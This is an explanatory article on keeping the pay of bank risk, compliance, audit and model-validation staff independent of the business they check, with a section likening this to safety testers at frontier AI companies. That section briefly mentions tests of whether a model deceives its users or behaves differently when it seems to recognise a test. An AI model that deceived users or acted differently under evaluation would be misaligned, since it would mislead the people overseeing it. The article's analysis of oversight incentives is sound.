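# Insulating the pay of risk and control staff from business results, in banks and at frontier AI companies

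## What does it mean to insulate a checker's pay, and why did the 2008 crisis raise the question?

Pay insulation means setting a checker's pay so that it does not rise or fall with the results of what he or she checks. Checkers are employees, such as risk managers, compliance officers and auditors, who examine the decisions of colleagues who earn the firm's revenue. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) made this an international principle for banks. The Forum was a committee of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that soon became the Financial Stability Board. A similar question has since come up at the companies that build the most capable AI models, which employ staff to test those models for danger and usually pay them largely in company shares.

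At a hypothetical bank, a risk officer approves or refuses the positions that a trading desk wants to take, and her bonus comes from the same fund as the traders' bonuses. The fund receives 10 per cent of the desk's profit for the year, and she gets 1 per cent of the fund. The traders bring her a position that should book $50 million of profit by December but could lose far more in four or five years' time. If she approves it, the fund grows by $5 million and her bonus by $50,000. If she refuses, she gets none of that and annoys the people she works with every day. She may well refuse anyway, but the bank has given her a financial reason to approve, and if she does, nobody reviewing the decision later can tell whether the $50,000 influenced her.

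### Who checks whom in a bank

The trading desk is a business area, a part of the firm that earns revenue and whose decisions someone else checks. The risk officer works in a control function, a unit that checks others' work instead of earning revenue. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international standards that national supervisors apply to banks. Its *Corporate governance* (2026) counts risk management, compliance and internal audit as control functions.

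Banks usually arrange these units in three lines of defence. The first line is the business area, which takes risks and must identify, manage and report them. The second line is risk management and compliance, which independently monitors and challenges the business area. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are working and reports to the board of directors. The scheme is also common outside banking. The Institute of Internal Auditors reissued its version in July 2026, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure stayed the same.

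The second line is in a more awkward position than internal auditors, who stay out of the work they audit. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision acknowledges that risk managers commonly work closely with individual business units. They need to do so to understand what the traders are doing. The Committee says they should still be sufficiently independent of those units and take no part in generating revenue. A bank can meet these conditions in its reporting lines and still pay the risk officer from the trading desk's fund.

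### The parts of a pay package

Variable pay depends on performance or on someone's discretion, as with a yearly bonus or a performance-based award of shares. The bonus pool is the sum from which a firm or unit pays its bonuses in a given year; the fund in the example is the desk's bonus pool. Equity means shares, options or similar claims whose worth follows the value of the company. Vesting is the process by which employees earn the right to keep the equity a company grants them, usually by staying for a set time.

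Three further terms concern money that a firm holds back or recovers. Deferral means paying part of an award years after the work it rewards. Malus means reducing or cancelling a deferred award before it is paid, and clawback means recovering pay that the employee has already received. Older documents can be misleading about the last two terms. In 2009 the Financial Stability Forum used "clawback" for what people in the field now call malus. In that arrangement, the firm puts a bonus into something like an escrow account and reverses it if the risks turn out badly.

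Suppose the bank defers half of the risk officer's $50,000 for five years, and the position collapses in the fourth. Malus would let the bank cancel the $25,000 it still holds. If she turned out to have broken the bank's policies when she approved the position, clawback would let the bank demand back the $25,000 it had already paid. Under ordinary vesting, as the Forum pointed out, an employee forfeits unvested shares only by leaving, so the failed position would reduce what she receives only if it lowered the share price or the bank dismissed her.

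Deferral and malus keep pay linked to the position but extend that link over the years in which losses might appear, while insulation removes the link. The Forum wanted deferral and malus for people who take risks, and insulation for people who check them.

### Four channels from business results to the checker

It is hard to insulate a checker's pay because business results can affect it in four ways, and a bank may block one and leave the others.

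One question is who sets the pay. If the head of the trading desk writes the risk officer's appraisal or proposes her raise, he can reward her for a year of cooperation without mentioning profit. The Financial Stability Forum treated this as a separate danger and wanted front-line staff to have no influence over what risk-control employees earn.

Insulation also depends on which measures decide the bonus. Even if the officer's own manager sets it, the manager might base it on the desk's profit or the number of deals she cleared on time. A measure tied to her own job would be something like how accurate her loss estimates proved to be.

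The source of the bonus pool matters even when the right person appraises the checker on the right criteria. If the chief risk officer appraises her solely on the quality of her checks, but her bonus comes from a pool filled by the desk's profits, a top grade is worth little in a year when the pool is empty. She also knows in January which decisions will help to fill it.

The last channel is the value of the checker's shares in the bank. It is weak for a single trade at a large bank. Suppose the officer owns $200,000 of shares in a bank worth $50 billion. If the position's $50 million profit raises the bank's value by the same amount, her shares gain 0.1%, or $200. The same approval would earn her $50,000 from the desk's bonus pool. The Forum similarly found that most employees below the top executives thought their own actions had almost no effect on the whole firm's performance. The share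 channel is stronger when a check concerns the whole bank, for instance when an auditor finds an error that would force it to restate its accounts.

Even a risk officer on a flat salary can be pressured, because she can still lose her job or see a more agreeable colleague promoted. To protect chief risk officers, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision says that the board or its risk committee should approve their dismissal, and that the bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A risk officer three levels further down has to rely on her chief for protection.

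Career prospects can create the same conflict as pay. Some banks encourage staff to rotate between business and risk jobs, and the Committee sees benefits in this, such as more respect for risk management and risk managers who understand the business. It adds that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run. That warning addresses the conflict of judging one's own past decisions, but it doesn't cover the conflict of an officer who hopes her next job will be on the desk she now checks.

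### What regulators thought had gone wrong

The Financial Stability Forum published its principles on pay on 2 April 2009, after surveying practice at major financial firms around the world and reading surveys commissioned by others. Its main finding was that most boards had treated pay as largely unrelated to risk. Board committees looked closely at the most senior executives' pay and left everyone else's to management. Human resources departments were often formally in charge of the pay system but had little real power. In practice, senior managers and the heads of business units set bonuses largely by bargaining, taking into account what competitors were paying, and risk was seldom a main influence.

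The Forum illustrated the result with two employees who earn the bank the same profit in a year. One is a trader who ends each day holding no positions, so the bank can lose money only during trading hours. The other originates long-term assets that bring in large fees at the start and may go bad at any point. Many pay systems would have rewarded the two about equally. Some large banks had tried to adjust pay for risk in the mid-1990s and given up. The Forum could not fully establish why, though people commonly blamed the limits of the available risk measures.

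The Forum wrote that in practice risk controls can be "overwhelmed, evaded, or captured by risk-takers", though it granted that in principle pay would not matter much if checkers stopped every trade that went beyond what the board would accept. Supervisors had relied on those controls for decades, and this had worked tolerably while most of a bank's risk sat in its loan book, where a separate credit department could watch it. By the 2000s there were many more ways of taking risk. The European Commission, in its *Commission Recommendation of 30 April 2009* (2009), reached the same view four weeks after the Forum, calling the separation of control staff from business units "necessary but no longer sufficient".

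Most of this concerns traders and executives, but control staff matter too because they vouch for the numbers that determine everyone else's bonus. Some exotic products have no market price, so the bank values them with a model, which the employees who run the business may influence. A generous valuation raises this year's profit, which raises bonuses. Risk and finance staff are supposed to keep the valuation accurate, but the Financial Stability Forum concluded that they lose their independence if short-term measures weigh heavily in their own pay.

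Another of the Forum's observations complicates the case for insulation. In years when a firm lost money, most employees at most firms still received a large part of the bonuses they had got in the boom. The Forum thought that this gave people less reason to draw attention to excessive risks taken by others, because the losses would barely affect their own pay. The same applies to a fully insulated checker, whose bonus doesn't depend on how a reckless trade turns out. Insulation removes a reason for her to keep quiet, but any reason to speak up has to come from something other than her bonus.

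The Forum called pay "one factor among many" in the crisis. It noted that few people thought pay was the sole cause, or that changing pay alone would prevent another crisis, but it argued that other reforms would work less well without changes to pay. It also reported that in multiple surveys over 80 percent of market participants believed pay practices had played a role in the build-up of risk, though this measures opinion, and "played a role" is a weak claim. Hildebrand (2009), then vice chairman of the Swiss National Bank's governing board, went further in an April speech, *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*, saying that bonuses had "fueled" the risk-taking that undermined the financial system. *Compensation Practices*, the Financial Stability Board's current web page, calls pay "a key contributing factor". The wording has become stronger over the years, and the Forum's 2009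 version is safer to rely on. On control staff in particular, the Forum argued from incentives and did not present cases of risk officers who had approved bad trades for the sake of a bonus.

The leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, endorsed the principles in London that April and backed more detailed standards in Pittsburgh in September.

### The safety tester at a frontier AI company

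A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety testers are the employees who test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or who judge what the results mean for its release. Their work informs the release decision, in which the company chooses to deploy, delay, restrict or withhold a model, whether for outside customers or its own staff.

Before that decision, a tester typically picks a danger, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and builds tasks that would reveal it. She then tries to find the most the model can do, sometimes by giving it extra tools or testing a version without its usual safeguards. Other tests cover conduct, such as whether the model deceives its users or behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test. She compares the results with any thresholds the company has set, writes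 them up, and says whether she thinks the safeguards are good enough.

Much of this work requires judgement. If the model fails a task, the tester has to decide whether it lacks the ability or she set the task up badly, and whether another two weeks of trying would change the answer. She also has to decide whether a score just under a threshold is reassuring or a reason to test again. Much like a bank employee checking the valuation of an asset that has no market price, she can lean a little towards the convenient answer without writing anything false, and an outsider would struggle to notice.

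AI companies vary more than banks in who does this checking and how separate the checkers are from the people who want to ship. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) notes that responsibility for managing AI risk is not always clear, and proposes using the banks' scheme to assign it. Under that scheme, the teams that build and sell a model would be the first line, and testers with the authority to delay a release would be in the second.

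All four channels can affect a tester, but their relative strength changes. An AI company may have no trading desk or desk-level bonus pool. Shares matter much more to a tester's decision than they did to the risk officer's decision on one trade, because an AI company may depend on a handful of models, and delaying the most important one can affect what investors think the whole company is worth. If a tester held the same $200,000 of shares as the risk officer, and a delay took 5 per cent off the company's value (an invented figure), her warning would cost her $10,000, fifty times what the risk officer's shares would have gained from the $50 million trade. The shares can also give her a reason to warn, since they would fall if the company released a model that went on to do serious and public harm.

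## What do banking rules say about the pay of risk, compliance and audit staff?

Since 2009, the main banking rules have all called for banks to pay control staff for how well they do their own jobs, regardless of how much the business areas they check earn. The rules differ in how strict they are, which employees they cover and whether a supervisor can enforce them.

### The international principles of 2009

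The Financial Stability Forum's April 2009 principles require staff in financial and risk control to be independent, have appropriate authority, and receive pay that is "independent of the business areas they oversee and commensurate with their key role" (Principle 3).

The second half of that phrase concerns how much a bank pays. A bank could insulate the risk officer from the earlier example by cancelling her bonus. But if she earned a salary of $150,000 and a bonus of $50,000, she would lose a quarter of her pay, and the best people in her department would start asking about jobs on the trading desk. The Forum warned that if pay is too low, control staff may not be good enough for their tasks and their authority may suffer. So the bank has to replace the lost money with a higher salary or a bonus that doesn't depend on the desk's results. The Forum set no benchmark for "commensurate",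 and it said it did not mean to prescribe particular levels of pay.

The only justification the Forum gave in the principle itself is that control staff help set everyone else's bonuses. The same reasoning applies at least as well to a risk officer deciding whether to refuse a trade.

In September the Forum's successor, the Financial Stability Board, published its more specific *Implementation Standards* (FSB, 2009). Under Standard 2 of the nineteen, banks should set the pay of risk and compliance staff "independently of other business areas" and high enough to attract qualified and experienced people. They should base performance measures "principally" on whether the risk or compliance function has achieved its objectives.

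The word "principally" allows a minority of the bonus to depend on something else, which the Board did not specify. Principle 3 also covers finance staff, who check the profit figures, while Standard 2 names only risk and compliance staff. Neither text names internal audit.

These documents do not bind banks directly. The FSB asked national supervisors to implement the standards and to demand prompt remedial action from banks that fell short. According to the FSB, the Basel Committee followed in January 2010 with a methodology for supervisors who review individual banks' pay. Whether risk officers could rely on the standards depended on how their national authorities acted on them.

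### The EU's version

The European Union put the principle into law through its Capital Requirements Directive, which member states must write into their national laws. Under paragraph 2(e) of *Article 92 Remuneration policies*, member states must ensure that staff in control functions are independent from the units they oversee and have appropriate authority. Banks must pay these staff according to how far they achieve the objectives of their functions, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control".

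This is stricter than Standard 2, because EU legislators left out "principally". Suppose the bank based most of the risk officer's bonus on her own objectives but kept a 10 per cent weight on the trading desk's profit. The bank could defend that under the FSB's wording but would struggle to under Article 92, since a tenth of her bonus would still depend on the desk's profit. The term "control functions", as usually defined, also covers internal auditors. However, the wording only rules out a link to the areas the risk officer controls, which leaves open whether her bonus may depend on the profits of the whole bank.

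Point (e) contains no warning about low pay like the Forum's. Under point (g), basic salary should mainly reflect experience and responsibility, while variable pay should reflect sustainable, risk-adjusted performance and performance beyond what the job description requires. For someone whose job is to find problems, this suggests that the salary covers finding ordinary problems and a bonus is for catching those a competent colleague would have missed.

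Point (f) requires the remuneration committee, a committee of the board, to directly oversee the pay of senior officers in risk management and compliance. If a bank has no such committee, the board in its supervisory role must do it. This makes it harder for a chief executive to quietly punish a difficult chief risk officer through their bonus, although an executive may still propose the amount, since overseeing pay does not require the committee to set it. Senior internal auditors are covered by point (e) but not by point (f).

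Paragraph 2 of the article applies to staff whose work has a material impact on the bank's risk profile, known as identified staff. Under paragraph 3, this group must include at least the board, senior management and anyone with managerial responsibility for a control function. It must also include employees who earned at least €500,000 in the previous year and at least as much as the average board member or senior manager, but only if they work in a material business unit and significantly affect its risks.

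The head of risk is always on the list, but a risk officer three levels down may not be, and a large salary would not put her on it. Countries and banks can go beyond the minimum. As the article is worded, though, the protection is most certain for the most senior control staff, whose pay the board already oversees, and less certain for those who deal with traders every day.

### Turning "objectives" into an appraisal

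The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, issues guidelines on pay for supervisors and banks. Under the version published in 2021, which replaced that of 2015, a bank should appraise control staff mainly against control objectives and separately from the units they check. This applies even where control staff took part in a business decision, such as by helping to approve a new product. If a risk officer signs off a new type of loan and it sells well, the sales should not count towards her bonus.

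The objectives are easy to get wrong. If a bank counts how many proposals its risk officers process on time, they have a reason to approve, because a refusal usually starts an argument that takes weeks. Counting refusals would be no better, because an officer could earn her bonus by blocking sound proposals. Better measures, such as the accuracy of her loss estimates or the quality of the reasoning in her files, take longer to assess and depend more on someone's opinion.

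A bank could also follow the letter of the rule but defeat its purpose. If it writes "support the growth of the business" into the risk department's objectives, it can pay the risk officer according to her function's objectives and still reward her for approving business. Someone would have to read the objectives to notice the problem, but a supervisor would then have some grounds to object under Article 92, which requires a bank's pay policy to include measures to avoid conflicts of interest and to undergo an independent internal review every year.

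### Personal duties since 2026

Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024), a law firm's briefing, explains that the EU's latest directive on banks revises the framework for assessing whether senior managers are suitable and adds requirements for "key function holders". These are people who have significant influence over a bank's direction without sitting on its board, including the heads of internal control functions. Member states have to apply the directive's new rules on senior managers and governance from January 2026.

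Article 88 of the directive, in the text published by the Council of the EU, now requires banks to draw up a statement of each key function holder's role and duties and a map of who reports to whom. Banks must give both to supervisors on request. If a head of risk in fact answers to the head of trading, the map should show it. Under Article 65, supervisors may penalise key function holders, and other staff with a material impact on the bank's risk, if they are responsible for a breach of the banking rules.

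These provisions concern duties and penalties rather than pay, but the threat of a personal penalty might give a head of risk a reason to speak up, which insulated pay does not. The penalties apply only to breaking the rules, though, and a risk officer who approves a legal but foolish position has probably broken none.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority combined the European and international wording in *Control Functions*, chapter 8 of the Remuneration part of its rulebook. Rule 8.1 repeats the EU's requirements almost word for word and adds that firms must pay control staff "adequately to attract qualified and experienced employees". The Authority's note to the rule cites both Article 92(2)(e) and Standard 2. Rule 8.2 gives the remuneration committee direct oversight of senior risk and compliance officers' pay, as in the EU.

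Because of the added words, a UK bank cannot satisfy the rule just by taking away the risk officer's bonus. If risk staff then leave and the bank can only replace them with people who don't understand its products, it has a regulatory problem as well as a staffing problem. Like the international texts, the UK rule gives no figure, and "adequately" probably means whatever the labour market requires.

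The rules date from July 2015 and still had this wording in May 2025. Later in 2025, the UK regulators shortened the period over which banks must defer senior staff's bonuses. This change affects when a chief risk officer receives her bonus, but not whose results determine its size.

### The United States

Four US banking agencies, including the Federal Reserve, wrote in their *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies* (2010) that incentive pay for risk-management and control staff "should not be based substantially on" the financial performance of the units they review. Under the guidance, the measures used to set this pay should depend "primarily" on the objectives of the staff's own function, such as adherence to internal controls. Pay should also be high enough to attract and retain qualified people.

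"Substantially" and "primarily" make this softer than the EU's wording, and the agencies did not say what share would count as substantial. The bank that kept a 10 per cent weight on the desk's profit would have a reasonable defence under it. On a $50,000 bonus, $5,000 would still depend on the desk's profit, which is much less than before but gives the risk officer some reason to want the desk to have a good year.

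The agencies said more than other regulators about how control staff come under pressure. They warned that employees whose bonuses depend on a risk measure may try to influence the measure, or the information and judgements behind it. If they succeed, they damage the bank's risk control as well as its bonus system, because both rely on the same measures. The agencies therefore wanted control staff with enough skill and experience to resist pressure from colleagues who would gain from a different figure.

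They also wanted risk managers to have a say in designing other employees' incentives. A risk manager might approve the risk measures used to set traders' bonuses, or compare the risks traders took with what the bank paid them. If she were paid from the trading desk's bonus pool, she would be approving a measure that helped set her own bonus.

Regulators don't simply leave pay to a bank's shareholders, because shareholders may tolerate more risk than is safe for the bank. Banks benefit from a public safety net, which includes deposit insurance and emergency loans from the central bank. Shareholders keep the profit if a gamble succeeds, but others bear part of the loss if it fails badly enough. The agencies therefore concluded that a pay package can align employees' interests with those of shareholders and still be unsafe.

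The agencies received 34 written comments on the draft. Some banks and trade groups worried about losing staff to competitors, and some commenters wanted an exception for whatever pay a bank considered necessary to recruit or retain staff. The agencies refused, saying that attracting skilled people was an important purpose of pay but did not override safety. Other commenters thought there was too little evidence that incentive pay had caused harm. The agencies could cite in response an industry survey in which 98 per cent of responding wholesale banks agreed that pay practices had contributed to the crisis. This is again only opinion, although banks had little reason to exaggerate. The survey also concerned pay in general, so it is weak evidence about risk and compliance officers.

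The document is guidance, which the agencies said in a footnote they use to identify practices they would consider unsafe or unsound, or that would help a bank operate soundly. A month later, in section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, Congress went further and told financial regulators to act jointly against incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks. Regulators proposed rules in 2011, 2016 and 2024, the last time without the Federal Reserve, but have not completed one. The table compares the wording that came into use.

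| Text | Staff it covers | What their pay should follow | Adequate pay? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Forum, Principle 3 | Financial and risk control | Nothing from the business areas they oversee | Yes | International principle |
| FSB, Standard 2 | Risk and compliance | "Principally" the function's objectives | Yes | International standard |
| *Article 92 Remuneration policies*, paragraph 2(e) | Control functions | The function's objectives, independent of the areas they control | No mention | EU directive, through national law |
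| Prudential Regulation Authority, rule 8.1 | Control functions | As in the EU | Yes | Binding rule |
| Federal Register guidance of 2010 | Risk management and control | "Primarily" the function's objectives, not "substantially" the unit's results | Yes | Supervisory guidance |

### Model validators and "effective challenge"

The model validator is the bank employee who most resembles an AI safety tester. In a bank, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the value of a product that has no market price. One team builds a model that a business area wants to use, and the validator examines it before its first use and at intervals afterwards. She may find that the bank should restrict, change or reject the model, which is likely to annoy the team that built it and the people waiting to use it.

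For fifteen years, the main US text on this work was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted its own version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which describes in some detail what validators do.

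The validator first checks whether the model makes sense. She reads the documentation, questions the assumptions and the choice of data, and changes the inputs slightly to see whether the results change sharply. Once the bank is using the model, she monitors whether it still suits the bank's products and customers, and compares its results with those of other models. She also checks its forecasts against what happened.

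Suppose a model estimates the trading loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days, the bank should expect two or three larger losses. If there are seven, something may be wrong. But if five of the seven came in the same week of market panic, the validator must decide whether the model left out something important or the bank was unlucky. The FDIC wanted validators to look for such clusters, and accepted that these tests do not always give clear answers. The validator's judgement then decides whether the model stays in use, and an employee with a reason to prefer one answer could usually find a respectable argument for it.

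The regulators' remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. They said it depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence". A validator with no stake in the result is of little use if she can't follow the mathematics or if everybody ignores her. A respected expert who gains from approving the model may be worse than no validator, because her approval will reassure people.

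The FDIC version says that challenge is stronger when it is more separate from model development and "supported by well-designed compensation practices and corporate culture". It later adds that banks can support the right incentives by tying pay and appraisal standards "directly to the quality of model validations" and to how critical and unbiased the review was. This goes further than Article 92, which lets the bank choose the objectives, because the regulators named the quality they wanted banks to reward, although they did not explain how to measure it.

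They also wrote that validators should generally be people who neither built nor use the model and "do not have a stake in whether a model is determined to be valid". A bonus for getting a model approved is plainly a stake, and a validator's hope of joining the development team next year might be one too. Taken literally, the term would also include any shares in the bank whose price depended on the model, although a single model rarely has much effect on the value of a large bank.

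The regulators allowed a model's developers and users to do some of the validation work, because they know the model best, provided that an independent person reviews that work critically and does further checks. They wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and that supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes. A validator in a different department with a different boss may still approve everything. One sign of validators' influence is how often the bank has changed a model, or the way it uses one, because of their findings.

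The regulators were sceptical about relying on the people who use a model to find its faults. Users tend to challenge the parts that affect their own results or pay, but let errors in their favour pass. A trader will complain about a model that undervalues his positions, but may say nothing, or not even notice, if it overvalues them. The regulators presented this as supervisory experience and gave no figures, but it is a good reason to want a checker whose pay doesn't depend on the same results.

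The FDIC also wanted validation staff to have explicit authority to challenge developers and users, and to take problems to someone senior enough to have them fixed. If validation reveals significant deficiencies, the bank should either resolve them before using the model or use it only under very tight constraints.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). Its cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling.

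The new guidance keeps the term "effective challenge" but now says the people doing the challenging should have appropriate expertise, enough standing and influence to bring about change, and "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". Competence and influence remain under slightly different names, but independence has replaced incentives. Incentives come up later, in a passage on governance, where the agencies mention possible conflicts of interest such as "misalignment of incentives between different reporting lines", for instance between the groups that develop models and those that validate them. The guidance does not mention compensation.

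The omission may not mean that the agencies changed their minds about pay. The new text is much shorter than the old one and leaves out much else, and the cover letter gives no reason for this change. "Sufficient independence" could easily include independent pay, since a validator whose bonus depends on approving models is hardly independent. But a bank could also read it as covering only reporting lines, and a validator who wants a different bonus scheme can no longer quote the old passages to her manager.

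The agencies also loosened other parts of the guidance. They wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure". An "urgent business need" may now justify using a model before validation is complete, as long as the bank pays more attention to the model's limits, explains them to the relevant people and puts suitable controls in place. The FDIC version of the old guidance listed a shortage of data or other limitations as the reasons for going ahead without the necessary validation. A business area that wants to use a model quickly can more easily claim urgency than a lack of data.

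The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude from the guidance generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. They call these models "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its existing risk management. The federal guidance on how independent a model's validator should be therefore applies when a bank uses a conventional statistical model to approve loans, but no longer applies if the bank replaces that model with an AI agent.

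## Do bank control staff still gain when the whole bank does well?

Bank control staff usually still gain when the whole bank does well. The rules stop a bank from tying a risk officer's pay to the profits of the trading desk she checks, but they allow her bonus to depend partly on the whole bank's results, and generally require this for senior control staff in the EU. This hardly affects any single decision at a large bank, because one trade or product is a small part of the whole, but it matters a great deal at a firm with only one important product.

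### Principle 3 and Principle 5

Principle 3 of the Financial Stability Forum's April 2009 document requires the pay of control staff to be independent of the business areas they oversee. Under Principle 5, firms should "link the size of the bonus pool to the overall performance of the firm", and bonuses should "diminish or disappear" when the firm, a division or a business unit does badly. The Forum made no exception to Principle 5 for control staff and did not explain how the two principles fit together.

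They are compatible if a bank sets the size of the bonus pool separately from how it divides the pool. It could fund one pool from the whole bank's profit and give the risk officer a share that depends only on the quality of her checks. Suppose the bank from the earlier example earns $5 billion a year and puts 10 per cent of it, $500 million, into the pool. If she approved the trade expected to make $50 million, it would add $5 million to the pool, or 1 per cent, and her $50,000 bonus would grow by $500, compared with the $50,000 she stood to gain when her bonus came from the desk's own pool.

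Banks have a good reason to keep some link between control staff's pay and the whole bank's results. The Forum observed that employees have less reason to point out other people's excessive risks when the losses affect their own pay less. A risk officer whose bonus shrinks when the bank makes a loss has a reason to stop a trade that could cause one.

The two principles conflict more as the desk grows relative to the bank. If the desk were the whole bank, Principle 3 would call for a bonus that did not depend on the desk's profit, while Principle 5 would call for a pool that rose and fell with it.

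A firm-wide pool also leaves open who divides it. In one arrangement the Forum considered, senior executives would allocate the pool at their discretion to business units, or even to individual employees quite far down the hierarchy. The Forum warned that managers and senior staff would probably spend a good deal of time on internal politics to get money for themselves and their teams. A compliance officer who had held up an executive's favourite project would be in a weak position. The Forum wanted control functions to influence the pay of business units instead, with lower bonuses for staff and managers of a unit that did badly in audit, compliance or risk reviews.

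### Shares, deferral and malus under Article 94

Article 94 of the Capital Requirements Directive (EU 2013, amended 2019) requires the variable pay of identified staff to be linked to the results of the whole bank. It has no general exception for control functions, and it applies in addition to Article 92, which separates control staff's pay from the results of the areas they check.

Under point (a), the bank must base performance-related pay on a combination of the individual's performance, the performance of "the business unit concerned" and the bank's overall results. For a head of compliance, the business unit presumably means the compliance department, since the two articles would otherwise contradict each other. The performance-related pay of a head of compliance therefore still depends partly on the bank's overall results.

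Suppose the head of compliance earns a salary of €300,000 and a bonus of €150,000. The bank must pay at least half of the bonus, €75,000, in shares or similar instruments that she has to keep for some time. It must also defer at least 40 per cent of the bonus, €60,000, for at least four to five years, or at least 60 per cent if the bonus is particularly high. If it defers €60,000 over five years, she can receive no more than €12,000 of it a year on average. At least half of both the deferred part and the rest must be in instruments, so each year's bonus gives her a stake in how the bank does over the next five years.

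Where possible, these instruments should include not only shares but also debt that the bank can write down or convert into shares if it gets into trouble. Such debt seems better suited to control staff, because its holders gain little from an unusually profitable year but can lose a lot in a crisis. However, the directive calls for a balance between shares and such debt, so a bank can't easily leave shares out.

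The bank's results can affect even a bonus based only on a control officer's own work. Under point (n), the bank may pay the bonus only if the bank's overall financial situation can sustain it. If the bank does badly, total variable pay should generally shrink considerably, including through malus or clawback. The head of compliance could do excellent work all year and lose most of her bonus because of a loss on a trading desk.

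The bank must also be able to apply malus or clawback to up to all of a control officer's bonus for her own conduct. Its criteria must cover staff who took part in, or were responsible for, conduct that led to significant losses. A bank might apply this to a head of compliance who carelessly approved a disastrous product. The directive doesn't mention the opposite mistake, blocking a sound product, so the threat of malus probably makes her somewhat more cautious.

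She also cannot remove the link herself. Under point (p), identified staff must promise not to use personal hedging to undermine the effect of their pay arrangements. This makes sense for traders, who could otherwise escape the consequences of their risks. But it also means that a checker who feels uneasy about judging products while holding shares in the bank cannot insulate her pay by making a bet that pays out when the share price falls.

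### The bonus cap and the exemptions

Article 94 limits variable pay to 100 per cent of fixed pay. Member states may let shareholders raise the limit to 200 per cent, by a majority of at least 66 per cent if at least half the shares are represented, or 75 per cent otherwise. Employees who would benefit directly may not vote any shares they own. The cap limits how much of control staff's pay can depend on the bank's results, but it doesn't cover shares they have kept from earlier years.

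Smaller banks are exempt from the requirements on instruments and deferral if their assets averaged no more than €5 billion over the previous four years and EU law does not class them as large. Member states may lower this threshold, or raise it to as much as €15 billion for banks that meet further conditions. At any bank, the same exemption covers employees whose yearly variable pay is no more than €50,000 and no more than a third of their total pay. The cap, malus and the test of whether the bank can afford the bonus still apply.

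If the risk officer from the earlier example earned her $150,000 salary and $50,000 bonus in euros, she would just qualify for the individual exemption, and the bank could pay her whole bonus in cash immediately. Her chief, with a larger bonus, would have to take half of it in instruments. Member states can withdraw the exemption based on the nature of someone's job. Where they keep it, the people who check trades every day may hold fewer shares than the head of their department, who has more power to stop a product.

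The United Kingdom has moved away from these rules. Shamsee, Loxley and colleagues (2025), writing for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, report that UK regulators had already removed the bonus cap and were reducing the minimum deferral period to four years. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, deferral had lasted up to seven years for higher-paid senior managers, who then had to keep their shares for another six to twelve months. The regulators abolished that extra period and strongly encouraged firms to consider risk-management failures when setting bonuses. A UK chief risk officer may therefore be able to sell each year's shares sooner, but the size of the award is no longer capped.

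### How much of the pay is fixed

The simplest way to weaken the link between control staff's pay and the bank's results is to pay them a higher salary and a smaller bonus. The European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines call for control staff to receive mostly fixed pay. They also call for banks to consider capping control staff's bonuses at a significantly lower share of salary than bonuses in the business units those staff check. The bonuses should depend mainly on control objectives but may also depend to some extent on the whole bank's performance.

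The guidelines do not quantify "to some extent". A bank could probably defend basing 20 per cent of a compliance officer's bonus on its overall profit, but 60 per cent would be hard to reconcile with a bonus based mainly on control objectives. "Mostly fixed" also adds little under the ordinary cap, which already makes fixed pay at least half of everyone's package. The phrase matters most at banks whose shareholders have approved the 200 per cent limit.

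It is hard to tell from the latest figures whether banks pay control staff this way. The EBA's *High earners Dashboard* (2026) covers people who earned at least €1 million in 2024. Of the 2,266 at banks and other firms under the same pay rules, 53 (about 2 per cent) worked in independent control functions and 904 (about 40 per cent) in investment banking. The EBA doesn't say how many people work in each area, so its figures don't show how likely control staff are to earn that much.

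On average, high earners' variable pay was 98.5 per cent of their fixed pay, up from 87.8 per cent a year earlier. The dashboard does not give this ratio by function, so it can't show whether the 53 received smaller bonuses relative to their salaries than the investment bankers did. The directive requires supervisors to collect high earners' salaries, bonuses and business areas, so the agency could probably publish the comparison.

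The figures do show that a few banks pay control staff very well, but 49 of the 53 were identified staff. Unless their banks were small enough to be exempt, those 49 had to take at least half of any sizeable bonus in shares or similar instruments.

### What one refusal costs

How much this matters to a decision depends mostly on the product's size relative to the firm. Suppose the head of compliance has a salary of €300,000 and a bonus of €150,000. The bank bases 80 per cent of the bonus on compliance objectives and 20 per cent, or €30,000, on the whole bank's profit, and this second part varies in proportion to that profit. She took half of each of her last four bonuses in shares and kept them all, so she owns €300,000 of shares. The example also assumes that the bank's value moves in proportion to its profit and that investors already expect the product to go on sale.

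Her bank sells a hundred products, and each earns 1 per cent of the bank's profit. If she blocks one, she loses 1 per cent of €30,000, or €300, from her bonus and 1 per cent of €300,000, or €3,000, from her shares. The total of €3,300 is about 0.7 per cent of her yearly pay. She might notice the loss, but a colleague's anger would probably bother her more.

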